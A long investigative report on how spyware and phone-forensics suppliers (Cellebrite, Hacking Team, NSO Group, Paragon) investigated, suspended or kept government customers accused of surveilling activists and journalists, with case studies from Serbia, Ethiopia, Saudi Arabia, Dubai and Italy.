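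Serbia's police called the report "absolutely incorrect" but added that other police forces used the tool in the same way, according to iNFOnews' *Serbian police use mobile phone spyware to keep track of opponents*. In making that comparison, the police more or less conceded that they used the tool. BIA said it worked only within Serbian law and could not comment on "nonsensical allegations" (Euronews, 2024).

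The Norwegian foreign ministry had paid for the Cellebrite tools as a donation to Serbia's interior ministry, and the UN Office for Project Services had managed the purchase. Norway called the alleged misuse "alarming" and said it expected the UN agency to investigate. Amnesty faulted both Norway and the agency for handing over such invasive tools without adequate checks or safeguards.

### The ten-week review

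On the day Amnesty published, Cellebrite said it was investigating and was prepared to take measures that could include ending its relationship with the agencies involved. It announced no suspension in the meantime.

Nine days later, on 25 December, seven men in plain clothes forced a 23-year-old student protester into a car in Belgrade and drove him to a police station. Amnesty International's *Cellebrite zero-day exploit used to target phone of Serbian student activist* (2025), a briefing released on 28 February, reconstructs what happened to his phone. He switched it off at 18:36. Someone turned it on at 20:01 and had unlocked it by 20:37. They used hardware that imitated a webcam, sound cards and a mouse to exploit flaws in the code Android uses for such accessories. The imitation devices all reported the same version number, 12.34, which real products would not share. At 20:56 someone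 tried to install an unidentified app, but the phone appears to have blocked it. The student got his phone back after midnight.

Amnesty first gave Cellebrite detailed evidence of misuse in Serbia almost a month before this arrest. If Cellebrite had restricted the tools while it investigated, as the US State Department's guidance advises, and the restriction had worked on the customer's machines, the police might not have been able to open the student's phone. Amnesty told Cellebrite about his case on 31 January. Amnesty also found signs of at least two more cases that it did not document in the briefing.

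On 25 February 2025, ten weeks after the report, Cellebrite announced its decision to stop the use of its products "by the relevant customers at this time". In the statement, the company did not name the customers, say which of Amnesty's claims it had confirmed, or explain whether it had disabled the tools remotely or only withdrawn support. TechCrunch wrote that Cellebrite had suspended the Serbian police, whereas The Record's *Cellebrite cuts off Serbia over abuse of phone-cracking software against civil society* described the whole country as cut off. Cellebrite's wording could also refer to a single police department.

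Amnesty learned no more than reporters had about how long the suspension would last or under what conditions it would end. It was unclear whether the company had looked into the student's case, and BIA did not answer Amnesty's request for comment about the case. Ten Serbian organisations had filed criminal charges against the police and intelligence authorities over the surveillance, and a prosecutor registered their case in January 2025.

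### Jordan and Kenya

In January 2026 Citizen Lab published seven cases from Jordan involving Cellebrite's tools. They date from late 2023 to mid-2025, when the authorities were arresting people who protested in support of Palestinians in Gaza. In four cases the evidence is traces found on seized phones. In the other three it is police technical reports in court files, which record that the police used the tools or tried and failed to use them.

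In one of these files, the police needed only to find out whether a young activist's phone was logged in to a particular Facebook account, but they extracted everything on the phone. A screenshot in the court record shows the Cellebrite software's summary of the activist's images, emails, passwords and other accounts.

The Kenyan evidence concerns one man, Boniface Mwangi, an activist who plans to run for president in 2027. Police arrested him on 19 July 2025 and kept his devices until September. They returned his Samsung phone with its password protection removed, though he says he never gave them the password. Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) reports that the phone had traces of the same Android app as in Jordan, dated to the two days after his arrest.

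Cellebrite responded to the Jordanian findings by saying it would immediately disable its tools if their use in violation of human rights or local law was "substantiated", but it did not commit to an investigation, TechCrunch reported. After the Kenyan findings, its spokesperson, Victor Cooper, said that Cellebrite does not respond to "speculation". When TechCrunch asked why the company had acted differently in Serbia, Cooper called the situations "incomparable" and said that high confidence is not direct evidence. He did not reply when asked what the difference was. The Business and Human Rights Centre also asked Cellebrite about the Kenyan case and got no response.

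Cooper's distinction does not hold up well. Amnesty had used the same phrase, "high confidence", for its attribution of NoviSpy to BIA and for the Cellebrite traces on the student's phone. If the phrase disqualifies a finding, it should have disqualified the Serbian ones too. Jordan's court files are also direct evidence of use, because the police recorded which product they used. The Kenyan case is weaker because it depends on one app name and a period of custody, and Citizen Lab was still analysing the devices when it published.

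Cellebrite may have found more evidence in Serbia than Amnesty did. It could have compared Amnesty's dates with its licence records or questioned its customers, whose answers might have settled the matter, but it has published no such findings. It could have made the same enquiries in Jordan and Kenya, where, according to Citizen Lab, it did not appear to have cancelled contracts by June 2026.

### Countries that Cellebrite left altogether

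Cellebrite had required much less evidence when it withdrew from whole countries. It announced in 2020 that it would stop selling to China and Hong Kong, and in March 2021 it cancelled its contracts in Russia and Belarus. It left Bangladesh the same year. The company says it made these decisions, and chose not to do business in Macau and Venezuela, partly because of concerns about human rights and data security.

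Outside pressure came before at least two of Cellebrite's withdrawals. In September 2020 the Israeli lawyer Eitay Mack petitioned a Tel Aviv court over the company's sales to Russia's Investigative Committee, which had prosecuted opposition figures such as Alexei Navalny. Cellebrite left Russia six months later. Its exit from Bangladesh, where it had sold its tools to the Rapid Action Battalion, a police unit accused of torture and killings, followed a campaign by the digital rights group Access Now against its Nasdaq listing.

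Citizen Lab forensically confirmed the Pivovarov case in June 2026, five years after Cellebrite had left Russia. Cellebrite therefore left the Russian market without a published laboratory finding, but it kept its Jordanian customers after such a finding was published. A company can leave a country simply because it judges the risk too high, without accusing a particular agency of breaking a contract or explaining what would have counted as proof.

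Cellebrite's withdrawals were hard to enforce. Russian authorities extracted data from Pivovarov's phone on 17 June 2021, about three months after the cancellation, using equipment that could work offline and without updates. In Hong Kong, resellers reportedly kept supplying the authorities with the tools and updates. Cellebrite says that since March 2021 it has been able to stop an internet-connected device when its licence expires, and that it is moving all licences to annual subscriptions, under which a device will stop working as soon as its licence expires. If so, its decision about Serbia should have had more effect than the one about Russia, provided the Serbian agencies had the newer licences.

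### What Hacking Team's managers said in private

Unlike Cellebrite's, Hacking Team's internal discussions are public. In July 2015 an intruder put 400 gigabytes of the company's emails, documents and source code online, including messages about how to treat a customer that researchers had caught.

The customer was Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency (INSA). In December 2013 someone sent infected files over Skype to two employees of Ethiopian Satellite Television (ESAT), an independent broadcaster run by Ethiopians abroad. Two months later, the Citizen Lab report *Hacking Team and the Targeting of Ethiopian Journalists* (Marczak, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2014) described the case and identified the program as what appeared to be Hacking Team's spyware, which the company sold only to governments. Hacking Team replied to a letter from Human Rights Watch that its policies allowed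 it to suspend support if it found misuse.

The attacks resumed in November and December 2014. Citizen Lab (2015) attributed them to the same attacker, linked the attacker to Ethiopia and wrote that it "may be" INSA. One clue, according to Motherboard, was that the attacker had got into a victim's Gmail account from the internet address of a computer named INSA-PC. The attacker now appeared to be using two updated versions of the spyware, which suggests that Hacking Team kept supplying the customer after the first report.

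Hacking Team's managers were angry, mostly because INSA had let itself be caught. Horn Affairs' *Ethiopia* (2015) quotes an email in which the chief executive, David Vincenzetti, complained that "these geniuses" had reused an email address from the earlier attack. He ordered a temporary suspension of INSA's licence. The World (2015), citing emails translated by the news site The Intercept, reports that the operations chief, Daniele Milan, leaned toward closing the account because of INSA's "reckless and clumsy usage". The managers feared that careless customers would expose the spyware and the company's other clients.

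At least one employee raised the ethical question, writing that continuing with INSA would show that the company did not take its own policies on misuse seriously. Money was also a consideration, and Scoop's *Hacking Team unmasked* quotes the line "700k is a relevant sum" from the emails on Ethiopia.

Accounts of the suspension conflict. Eric Rabe, Hacking Team's spokesman, said that the company suspended the Ethiopian system in late 2014, ended the relationship in 2015 and rejected the idea of a new, more restricted contract. He conceded that Ethiopia could still have collected some data from existing surveillance during the suspension. But Human Rights Watch (2015) read the emails as showing that INSA still had access after March 2015. Hacking Team then gave INSA a temporary licence and in April began negotiating a new contract worth at least $700,000.

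By the time of the leak, INSA's licence had expired and the two sides had not finalised a new contract. Rabe's statement that the relationship had ended may therefore be literally true, but some managers had clearly been planning to resume it. Their proposal included months of training and a continuous presence at INSA, so that Hacking Team's staff could "supervise their investigative activities". This might have prevented some abuse, but it would also have made the customer less likely to get caught and left the company with no excuse for not knowing who the targets were.

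Hacking Team had told Human Rights Watch that it could not know whom its customers watched or why. This excuse was weak, because its support staff had repeatedly asked Ethiopian officials about intended targets so that bait emails would convince the people who received them. Human Rights Watch found no sign in the company's emails that anyone used the answers to check for abuse.

Sudan was another customer, and in 2014 a UN panel monitoring sanctions on the country asked Hacking Team about its sales there. The company suspended its Sudanese customer late that year. In January 2015 it told the panel that it was not currently selling to Sudan, but declined to discuss past sales. The suspension made this answer truthful, though it left most of the question unanswered. Vincenzetti wrote of a Turkish client, apparently the national police, that the company "could well decide to stop supporting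 them", and the managers planned a meeting in Milan about the incident. The police were still a customer in 2015.

Italy's government briefly went further than the company in restricting sales. In October 2014 the economic development ministry halted Hacking Team's exports and proposed to review each sale individually, citing the products' possible use for internal repression. Company executives lobbied senior officials, and the ministry withdrew these broad controls the following month. In April 2015 it gave the company a general licence for exports to members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral agreement on export controls.

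The leak also showed that Citizen Lab had been right about every country it had previously identified as a Hacking Team customer. While the company publicly questioned the findings, its engineers sometimes confirmed them in internal emails. This is unusually good evidence that forensic attribution works, at least for identifying the product and the country. It is also a reason to be wary when a supplier calls such research speculative, although it doesn't show what Cellebrite's own engineers think.

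### Why a supplier accepts the evidence in one country and not another

Cellebrite's choices may have depended more on the legal setting than on the strength of the forensic evidence. The company sells its tools for use with a warrant or consent. In Milanov's case, the Serbian police declared no legal basis for the search and hid it from him. Jordanian authorities invoked the country's cybercrime law in five of Citizen Lab's seven cases, and some of the searches produced evidence for court. Kenyan police had a search warrant when they seized Mwangi's devices. A compliance officer who checks only whether a legal procedure existed could condemn the Serbian search and accept several of the others.

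Cellebrite has not given this reason, and it would conflict with the company's promise to disable tools used in violation of "human rights or local law". A prosecution for criticising the police can follow Jordanian law and still violate freedom of expression. Citizen Lab argues that the UN Guiding Principles require Cellebrite to consider more than whether a warrant exists. Doing so consistently would probably lose Cellebrite a lot of business.

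The Serbian case also threatened Cellebrite in ways the others did not. The company insists that its products are not spyware, but Amnesty had shown police using them to install spyware. Amnesty's logs also helped Google's researchers find several flaws that Cellebrite's tools apparently relied on, and the tools can no longer use such flaws once phone makers fix them. Hacking Team's managers were furious with INSA over similar exposure. No public evidence shows that this exposure influenced Cellebrite, but a supplier has a much stronger commercial reason to drop a customer whose carelessness stops its tools from working than one that is equally abusive but more discreet.

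Cellebrite could settle some of the doubt about Jordan and Kenya itself. It advertises that its devices track everything users do with extracted data, and that these records are "auditable". It could ask the police for the records from the days when they held Mwangi's phone. If the police handed them over, the records would show whether they used the tool on it. Cellebrite has not said whether it asked for them.

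## The supplier's own misuse investigations: NSO Group

NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, has published a procedure for investigating customers accused of abuse, whereas Cellebrite will not explain how it does so. For several years, NSO Group also published how many investigations it opened and how many customers it cut off. Pegasus can infect a phone without the owner tapping on anything, then let an agency read messages, listen to calls and turn on the microphone or camera. In its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021*, the company counted 60 customers in 40 countries, about half of them intelligence agencies and most of the others police forces.

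NSO adopted the procedure in April 2020. By then researchers had been tracking Pegasus for almost four years, since the human rights campaigner Ahmed Mansoor received a suspicious text message and passed his phone to William Marczak of Citizen Lab.

### From complaint to investigation

NSO receives complaints from its own employees, from outsiders who write to a confidential email address, and from press and NGO reports that its compliance team monitors. In 2020, 11 of the 12 complaints came from outside the company. The procedure therefore depends on somebody noticing the spyware. But according to the English High Court judgment *Re Al M (Fact-finding)* (McFarlane, 2021), Pegasus is meant to leave no detectable trace at any stage of the surveillance. Most people whom an agency wrongly targets probably never find out, so they never complain.

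NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) describes how the compliance team starts with a preliminary review to determine whether there is enough information to investigate and whether the alleged attack was technically feasible. Staff note which agency the complaint names, when and where the infection supposedly happened, and why the complainant suspects Pegasus. They then check whether that agency is a customer and whether it had access to the product at the time.

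NSO can do all this from its own sales records, without asking the customer. The review lets NSO quickly dismiss a complaint about an agency that never bought Pegasus, but it puts victims at a disadvantage if they don't know which government attacked them. Seven of the 12 reports in 2020 went no further than this stage. NSO said that it either could not find enough information or found that the report clearly did not involve its system, but it did not say how many reports it closed for each reason.

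NSO's Management Committee then decides whether to open a full investigation. In 2021 its members were the chief executive, the chief product officer and the general counsel. By 2023 the head of the client business division had replaced the chief product officer, so an executive responsible for selling to governments helped decide whether to investigate them.

A second committee, which oversees governance, risk and compliance, reviews the results and helps choose the remedy. In 2021 it consisted of three NSO executives and two people from NSO's investor, Novalpina Capital. In 2023 NSO described only one member as an independent director, the media law scholar Yuval Karniel, whom it had listed as an external adviser in 2021.

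If the Management Committee approves a full investigation, it appoints a team led by an attorney. The team may interview people, meet the customer agency, check whether the agency has a public record of abuses, and hire a local law firm to help. It asks how the agency chose the target, what legal basis it had and what safeguards it applied. In one 2020 case, investigators held several meetings with an agency, including its top officials, and commissioned a review of the country's law before deciding that the agency had kept to its contract. The team is also supposed to compare the customer's conduct with international human rights norms, which is a broader test than checking whether a warrant existed.

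### The audit log

The best evidence in such an investigation is the audit log, in which Pegasus records what each operator did and which devices they targeted. NSO Group says neither the operator nor the agency can alter or delete it. An investigator who has a victim's phone number could use it to learn from the log which agency attacked the phone and when. Researchers working only from the phone can rarely establish this much. If the number were not in the log, that would clear the customer, provided NSO had picked the right customer to check.

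The log is weaker evidence of why an agency chose a target. A journalist's number in the log suggests misuse but doesn't prove it, because journalists can also be suspects in genuine criminal cases. By 2023 NSO had added an "operator statement", in which the operator affirms that an installation is legal, cites the relevant law and names the authority that approved it. An operator could lie, but the lie would be on record next to an official's name. NSO was still deciding which types of customers would have to use the feature.

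In 2021 NSO Group stressed that the contract obliges customers to provide the information in the log, which their own systems store in a tamper-proof form. In 2023 it wrote that investigators could audit operators' activities "with the customer's permission". Both statements can be true, since a customer who is contractually required to share the log may still be able to withhold it, even though tamper-proofing prevents them from forging it.

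Without the log, NSO has little evidence for investigating misuse. In a June 2020 letter, it told the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression that if a customer does not cooperate, it can review only metadata, which is not enough to determine whether misuse occurred. Human Rights Watch (2022) quoted the letter and pointed out that NSO had also claimed in it to monitor all users of its technology on an ongoing basis.

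### When a customer refuses to cooperate

The customer controls the evidence, so whether the procedure works depends largely on the penalty for refusing access. In 2021 NSO Group wrote that refusal to cooperate "shall lead to immediate suspension" of the right to use the system, but in 2023 it wrote that refusal "can result in the suspension" of that right until further notice.

Under the first wording, an agency that is hiding misuse gains nothing by refusing to open its log, because it loses Pegasus either way. NSO also does not have to prove the original allegation, because the refusal is reason enough to act. The second wording lets NSO decide case by case, which gives the agency a reason to refuse and then bargain.

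The change may reflect only legal caution. Neither sentence is contract language, and even in 2021 NSO said that under its standard agreements it "may" suspend or terminate a customer for misuse. In June 2022 Chaim Gelfand, its vice president for compliance, still told a European Parliament inquiry that NSO suspends and then terminates a customer that does not cooperate. Human Rights Watch called this claim impossible to verify. NSO's published totals do not show how often it has applied the rule, because they do not separate customers cut off for refusing to cooperate from those cut off for misuse.

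### Retraining, safeguards or termination

If investigators establish misuse, NSO can respond with measures ranging from retraining the customer to ending the relationship. NSO admits that it sometimes cannot determine what happened. It then adds safeguards and lets the customer keep using the spyware. The safeguards can include more training, a contractual ban on certain targets, a limit on the number of installations, or on-site audits by NSO or an independent auditor. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertain evidence, although it allows an agency that did abuse the spyware to keep it.

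NSO can also enforce a cut-off more effectively than Cellebrite could in Russia. By 2023 it had developed a "kill switch" that remotely shuts down a customer's entire Pegasus system and disconnects it from every infected phone. Only NSO can turn the system back on.

Gelfand testified that when NSO terminates a contract, it loses access to the data it needs for investigations. Under NSO's sample contract, the customer's duty to cooperate with inquiries continues after the agreement ends, but a former customer has little reason to honour it. A supplier in this position would do better to suspend the customer and secure a copy of the log before ending the contract.

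In January 2022 Human Rights Watch complained to NSO, sending evidence that someone had used Pegasus against Lama Fakih, the organisation's director for the Middle East and North Africa. NSO promised an initial assessment. On 27 June Gelfand replied that NSO had investigated to the best of its ability and had seen no evidence that any existing customer had targeted Fakih's number.

That answer could mean that the complaint was mistaken, that a former customer carried out the attack, or that a current customer did and gave NSO incomplete information. NSO does not publish a list of the customers it has dropped, so after more than five months Fakih could not tell which explanation was true.

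### What the figures cover

NSO's totals cover overlapping periods and do not always count the same things.

| Period | Reports of misuse | Full investigations | Customers cut off | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to June 2021 | not published | not published | 5 after misuse investigations, 5 more over human rights concerns | over $100 million |
| 2020 | 12 | 5 | 1 | not published |
| January 2021 to December 2023 | 39 | 19 | 6 | $57 million |
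| 2025 | not published | not published | not published | not published |

Of the five investigations in 2020, one led to termination and two to extra safeguards, while two were still open when NSO Group published the figures. For the later period, NSO wrote in one passage that reports received since January 2021 had led it to terminate its engagement with six customers. In another, it said it had "suspended or terminated" six in the previous two years, at a cost of $57 million, so some of them may only have been suspended. Adding the six to the earlier totals could count some customers twice, since both counts may include the first half of 2021.

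In about three years, NSO took action against six customers, roughly one in ten of the 60 it had in 2021 and the 56 it had in 2023, although all of them were supposed to have passed its vetting. NSO prefers a different measure, and says that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5 percent of the instances in which customers used Pegasus over three years. That percentage leaves out everyone who never discovered the spyware on their phone, so it is a poor measure of how common misuse is.

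NSO also credits its compliance programme with a significant reduction in reports of misuse from earlier years. But 39 reports in three years average 13 a year, slightly more than the 12 in 2020. Reports may well have fallen during 2022 and 2023 after a peak in 2021, when a consortium of news organisations led by Forbidden Stories published a large investigation of Pegasus. If so, the press coverage could explain the rise and fall at least as well as NSO's efforts.

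NSO explained the six terminations by citing findings of a "possibility of systematic product misuse". A possibility is a lower standard of proof than more likely than not, and lower than the "substantiated case of severe misuse" that NSO had named in 2021 as grounds for termination. But "systematic" suggests a pattern, so NSO may be quicker to drop an agency that seems to abuse Pegasus routinely than one that has certainly abused it once. A lower standard of proof for wider abuse would be defensible, because waiting for certainty exposes more people to harm, but NSO has not published such a rule.

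Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, reported that NSO's January 2026 report did not say how many customers it had rejected, investigated, suspended or terminated over human rights abuses. The report also omitted the total number of customers, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. For 2024, NSO had disclosed three investigations, one of which ended with a customer losing access. NSO presented the less detailed report as part of "a new phase of accountability" while it was trying to enter the US market. The US government had put the company on a trade blacklist in 2021.

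### Saudi Arabia: cut off and switched back on

Saudi Arabia bought Pegasus in 2017 for an installation fee of $55 million. After the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, NSO cancelled its Saudi contracts amid accusations that its tools were helping the government commit serious crimes. Bergman and Mazzetti (2021) reported in *Israel*, a New York Times article, that the Israeli government nevertheless encouraged NSO and two other companies to keep working with the Saudis.

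Saudi Arabia regained access to Pegasus, then nearly lost it again when its export licence expired and the Israeli defence ministry refused to renew it, citing Saudi abuse of the spyware. The Times of Israel's *Saudi crown prince called Netanyahu to renew kingdom’s NSO spyware license* summarises a later New York Times investigation. Without a licence, NSO could not maintain the system, which began to crash. Aides to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, NSO executives and Israeli officials failed to resolve the problem, so the prince phoned Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who ordered the ministry to fix it.

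That night a ministry official called NSO's operations room and asked staff to switch the Saudi system back on. The compliance officer on duty refused without a signed licence. The official replied that the order came from Netanyahu, and the officer agreed to accept an email from the ministry instead. Pegasus was soon running again in Saudi Arabia, and a courier delivered the stamped permit the next morning.

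Israel had a diplomatic reason to keep the Saudis happy. It wanted its airlines to fly over the kingdom, and these overflights were a critical part of the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements that established relations between Israel and several Arab states. Accounts of the timing differ. The Times of Israel places the phone call before the announcement of the accords, whereas Ynet, citing the *NYT*, reports that the ministry refused the renewal about a month after Israel had signed them. Netanyahu's office called it "a complete lie" that he had offered foreign leaders such systems in return for a political achievement. His office thus denied a bargain, but not necessarily the phone call or the order to the ministry.

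The compliance officer stopped NSO from running the system without the ministry's approval, but the only issue that night was the licence. The ministry had refused to renew it because of Saudi abuse, and nothing in the reported sequence suggests that anyone at NSO or the ministry re-examined that abuse before restoring the service. An export licence permits a company to serve a customer but doesn't require it to, so NSO could have refused, although that would have meant disappointing the ministry that approves all its other exports of Pegasus.

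The case also raises doubts about NSO's statistics. Its count of customers disconnected since 2016 may include Saudi Arabia, but NSO has not published how many customers it later reconnected.

### Dubai: the High Court and the supplier

In the summer of 2020, Princess Haya of Jordan and her former husband, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid al-Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai, were in litigation in London over their two children. On 5 August her solicitor, Fiona Shackleton, received two separate warnings that someone might have hacked her phone.

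One warning came from Marczak. McFarlane recounts that Marczak had been monitoring the phones of an activist from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which includes Dubai, and had noticed that the same suspected Pegasus servers were communicating with an internet address belonging to Shackleton's law firm. The other warning came from NSO. Shortly before midnight in Israel, a senior manager phoned Cherie Blair, a barrister who advised the company on human rights, and asked her to help contact Shackleton. The manager said someone might have misused the software to monitor Shackleton's and the princess's phones, and that NSO had made sure Pegasus could not access them again.

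This interim step was useful because it protected the apparent victims at once, before NSO had finished investigating and without shutting down the customer's whole system. The call also qualifies the claim in NSO's 2021 report that it has "no visibility" into how customers use Pegasus. NSO may have no routine view of customers' targets, but in this case it learned of two and could act on their phones individually.

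In October and November the court asked NSO for an account of its investigation, and NSO replied by letter in December. It said it could not name its customers but confirmed that it had terminated a customer's contract within weeks of the discovery, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Ruler of Dubai authorised hacking of ex-wife’s phone, High Court finds* (2021). Some press accounts, including AEJ UK's *UK judge rules on misuse of Pegasus spyware*, identified the customer as the UAE. This was probably the one termination NSO counted for 2020, which it said had followed the targeting of a "protected" individual.

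The court took much longer than NSO. The sheikh's lawyers first argued that an English court could not examine the acts of a foreign state, and they did not exhaust their appeals until March 2021. McFarlane, the most senior family judge in England and Wales, then had to decide whether the princess had proved that her allegations were more likely than not to be true (the "balance of probabilities"). The sheikh did not have to prove anything. The judge could not just pick the most likely suspect, because even the most likely of several governments may not be more than 50 percent likely to be responsible.

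The technical evidence was hard to obtain. Marczak had "high confidence" that a single Pegasus operator had hacked the phones of the princess and two of her solicitors, but only "medium confidence" that the operator was the UAE. The first court-appointed expert, the company IntaForensics, found no sign of surveillance. After reading Marczak's statement, it withdrew and told the court not to rely on its earlier reports. Its replacement, Alastair Beresford, a Cambridge professor of computer security, also found no trace of Pegasus at first. After checking Marczak's work, he judged the method and conclusions "sound", The Wire reports. A supplier that commissioned only a standard forensic examination could therefore have cleared its customer in good faith.

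In May 2021 McFarlane ruled that "servants or agents" of the sheikh had carried out the surveillance with his "express or implied authority", the Law Gazette reported when the court published the judgment that October. The judge found that the hackers had successfully hacked the princess's phone, but described the hacking of the solicitors' phones as "probable", according to Legal Futures' *Leading solicitors’ mobile phones hacked, Court of Appeal rules*. The hackers took 265 megabytes of data from the princess's phone.

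The sheikh denied the allegations and called the decision unfair and "based on an incomplete picture", according to DW's *UK court rules Dubai ruler hacked ex-wife's phone*. But he chose not to file any evidence on the issues, and he never applied to call his own expert, although the judge repeatedly said he would look favourably on such a request. His lawyers did cross-examine Marczak for at least seven hours.

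By NSO's account, the company ended the contract months before the court made any finding. It did not have to wait for a judge, because it knew who its customers were and could demand their logs. This was fast compared with Fakih's five-month wait, but the two cases are not equivalent. NSO uncovered the Dubai case itself, or at least learned of it independently of the victims, and the customer still had a contract that NSO could end. The victims were also a princess and a prominent lawyer in the middle of a court case, so NSO could hardly expect them to keep quiet.

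### Secrecy, victims and NSO's critics

Amnesty International's *NSO Group’s new transparency report is “another missed opportunity”* (2021) compared NSO's first report to "a sales brochure". Danna Ingleton, deputy director of Amnesty's technology programme, objected that NSO ignored remedies for victims and did not disclose all the legal challenges it faced, which left investors unaware of the risks. Amnesty was itself in conflict with NSO, having brought an unsuccessful legal case in Israel after one of its employees was targeted with the company's spyware in 2018.

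Amnesty's work on Morocco raises doubt about whether NSO acts on reports of misuse. In 2019 Amnesty revealed that someone had used NSO's spyware against two prominent Moroccan activists. A year later it found that the government was still using NSO's technology to spy on the journalist Omar Radi. If Amnesty's attribution is right, NSO either did not investigate after the first report or did not stop the customer. OCCRP's *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says* (2026) adds an insider's account that Morocco used Pegasus against a journalist.

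Other critics doubt that NSO's enforcement is real. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told The Record that NSO has presented no evidence of it, or even a list of the countries it has left because of abuse. She also disputed that Israel's export licensing is strict, citing approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said that NSO still has "no problem selling to autocrats". In February 2025 Amnesty found that two Serbian journalists had been targeted with Pegasus, the third time in two years that it had documented such attacks on Serbian civil society.

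NSO says its customers insist on secrecy. Police and intelligence agencies need to infiltrate criminal and terrorist networks without alerting them, and a suspect who learns that an agency owns Pegasus can take precautions. NSO therefore says it cannot confirm that a government is a customer or tell victims what it found, even when it has established misuse. It adds that secrecy hides the benefits of Pegasus as well as the abuses, because agencies cannot publicise the attacks they prevent. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* cites a letter in which NSO's lawyers also say the company has no insight into its customers' intelligence activities.

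Secrecy is a fair reason not to reveal who is under surveillance, and perhaps not to name an agency that still uses Pegasus lawfully, but it doesn't explain why NSO stopped publishing totals it had released for years without identifying anyone. NSO could also publish how many customers refused access to their logs, how many it reconnected after a cut-off, and how long investigations took.

An independent auditor could check individual cases without making customers' names public. NSO already lists independent audits among its safeguards for riskier customers. Its 2023 guidance for some of them also lets a mutually agreed third party review their records after an allegation, but only if the customer consents.

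A victim who gets nothing from NSO may still be able to sue the government responsible. In January 2026 a judge ordered Saudi Arabia to pay about £3 million to a dissident in Britain who had been targeted with Pegasus (Goodwin, 2026, *Saudi Arabia ordered to pay £3m to UK dissident*). But a victim first has to establish which government was responsible, and NSO's confidentiality rules prevent the company from telling them.

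## A customer that would not open its logs: Paragon and Italy

NSO's rules allow it to cut off a government that refuses to cooperate with an investigation. In June 2025, a rival, Paragon Solutions, publicly said it had dropped Italy as a customer for this reason. Italy's intelligence services disputed both the reason and the claim that Paragon had ended the contract.

Paragon is an Israeli-founded company with American owners. It sells its spyware, Graphite, only to governments, and its one-page website advertises "Ethical Cyber Defense", according to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists' phones were infiltrated with spyware*. Its two Italian customers were the foreign intelligence agency, AISE, and the domestic intelligence agency, AISI. Their contracts prohibited using Graphite against journalists and human rights activists. The licence also appears to have excluded some functions,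 such as turning on a phone's microphone or camera, according to the *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025) by COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the two agencies.

### WhatsApp's warning

The first evidence came from WhatsApp, which noticed suspicious activity in October 2024 and found and fixed the flaw behind it in December. An attacker would add the target to a WhatsApp group and send a PDF. When the target's phone automatically generated a preview of the file, the spyware was installed without the owner touching anything.

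On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 users that someone had probably targeted them with Paragon's spyware. Seven had Italian numbers. That evening Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, revealed that he was one of them. In 2024 a Fanpage journalist had gone undercover in the youth organisation of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party and recorded fascist songs and salutes. Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, of the migrant rescue organisation Mediterranea Saving Humans, also said they had been warned.

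WhatsApp could identify the targeted phones and the spyware, but not which customer had used it. Paragon's contracts did not bar its other government customers from targeting Italian numbers, so a foreign agency could also have hacked an Italian journalist's phone.

### Who ended the contract, and when

Paragon reacted within a week, according to *Owner of spyware used in alleged WhatsApp breach ends contract with Italy* (Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida, 2025), an article in The Guardian. An anonymous source told the newspaper that Paragon first suspended Italy "out of an abundance of caution", then terminated the contract after determining that Italy had broken the terms of service and an agreed ethical framework. Paragon would not confirm this. Meloni's office denied that the government or the domestic intelligence services were behind the attacks, and on 12 February the government told parliament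 that nobody had cancelled a contract.

According to the Italian account, Paragon and the agencies agreed on 14 February to stop using Graphite on new targets until the official inquiries were over. This wording does not specify whether the agencies could continue using it on existing targets. In May, COPASIR learned of a later decision to end the contract, but its report, published on 5 June, does not identify who made that decision.

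Four days later Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had offered the Italian government and parliament a way to determine whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato. The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit* reports that Italy chose not to proceed, so Paragon terminated its contracts there. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case* reports that Italian intelligence sources denied Paragon had acted unilaterally, saying both sides had signed a document on 12 April ending the relationship "without any further demands or obligations".

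The dates are consistent if Paragon decided to leave in February and the two sides completed the paperwork in April. Paragon's reported reasons are harder to reconcile. In February the reason was that Italy had broken the rules, but in June it was that Italy would not let the company check whether it had.

### The check that Italy declined

Graphite keeps two records on servers at the customer's premises. One is a database of the material taken from each target, which the customer can delete. The other is an audit log that the customer cannot erase. As in Pegasus, the log tracks use of the system, and it also records Paragon's maintenance visits. Paragon told COPASIR that it does not know whom its customers target. It therefore needed Italy's help to learn whether AISE or AISI had attacked Cancellato.

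Descriptions of the proposed check differ. Ynet's *Paragon spyware scandal deepens as Italy faces cover-up allegations* describes software that Paragon would have given the Italian authorities to look for Cancellato's number. The intelligence sources described a check of the agencies' system logs by a "private and foreign party". They called it invasive and said that Italy could not have verified its scope, method or results. They also said it would have exposed confidential data and damaged the agencies' reputation among foreign intelligence services.

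If Paragon's staff had searched the logs themselves, they might have seen other targets. Italian technicians could instead have run a search program from Paragon on an isolated machine and reported only whether the number appeared. They would still have had to make sure that the program did nothing else.

According to Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught*, COPASIR said on 9 June that it had declined Paragon's offer because it could query the system directly, which it considered equivalent. Its members had visited both agencies on 7 May and searched the database and the audit log for the number from Cancellato's WhatsApp warning, but found nothing. They also searched the authorisation files and found no request to monitor him by any means.

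The two methods are equivalent only if the records are complete. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) asks whether the committee was trusting the product's graphical interface. A politician searching for a number there can't easily tell whether someone has altered the underlying data or whether the agency has another installation. Paragon's engineers would have been more likely to notice. The committee's report also didn't mention Paragon's offer, and Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told The Record that this omission put the report's conclusions in question.

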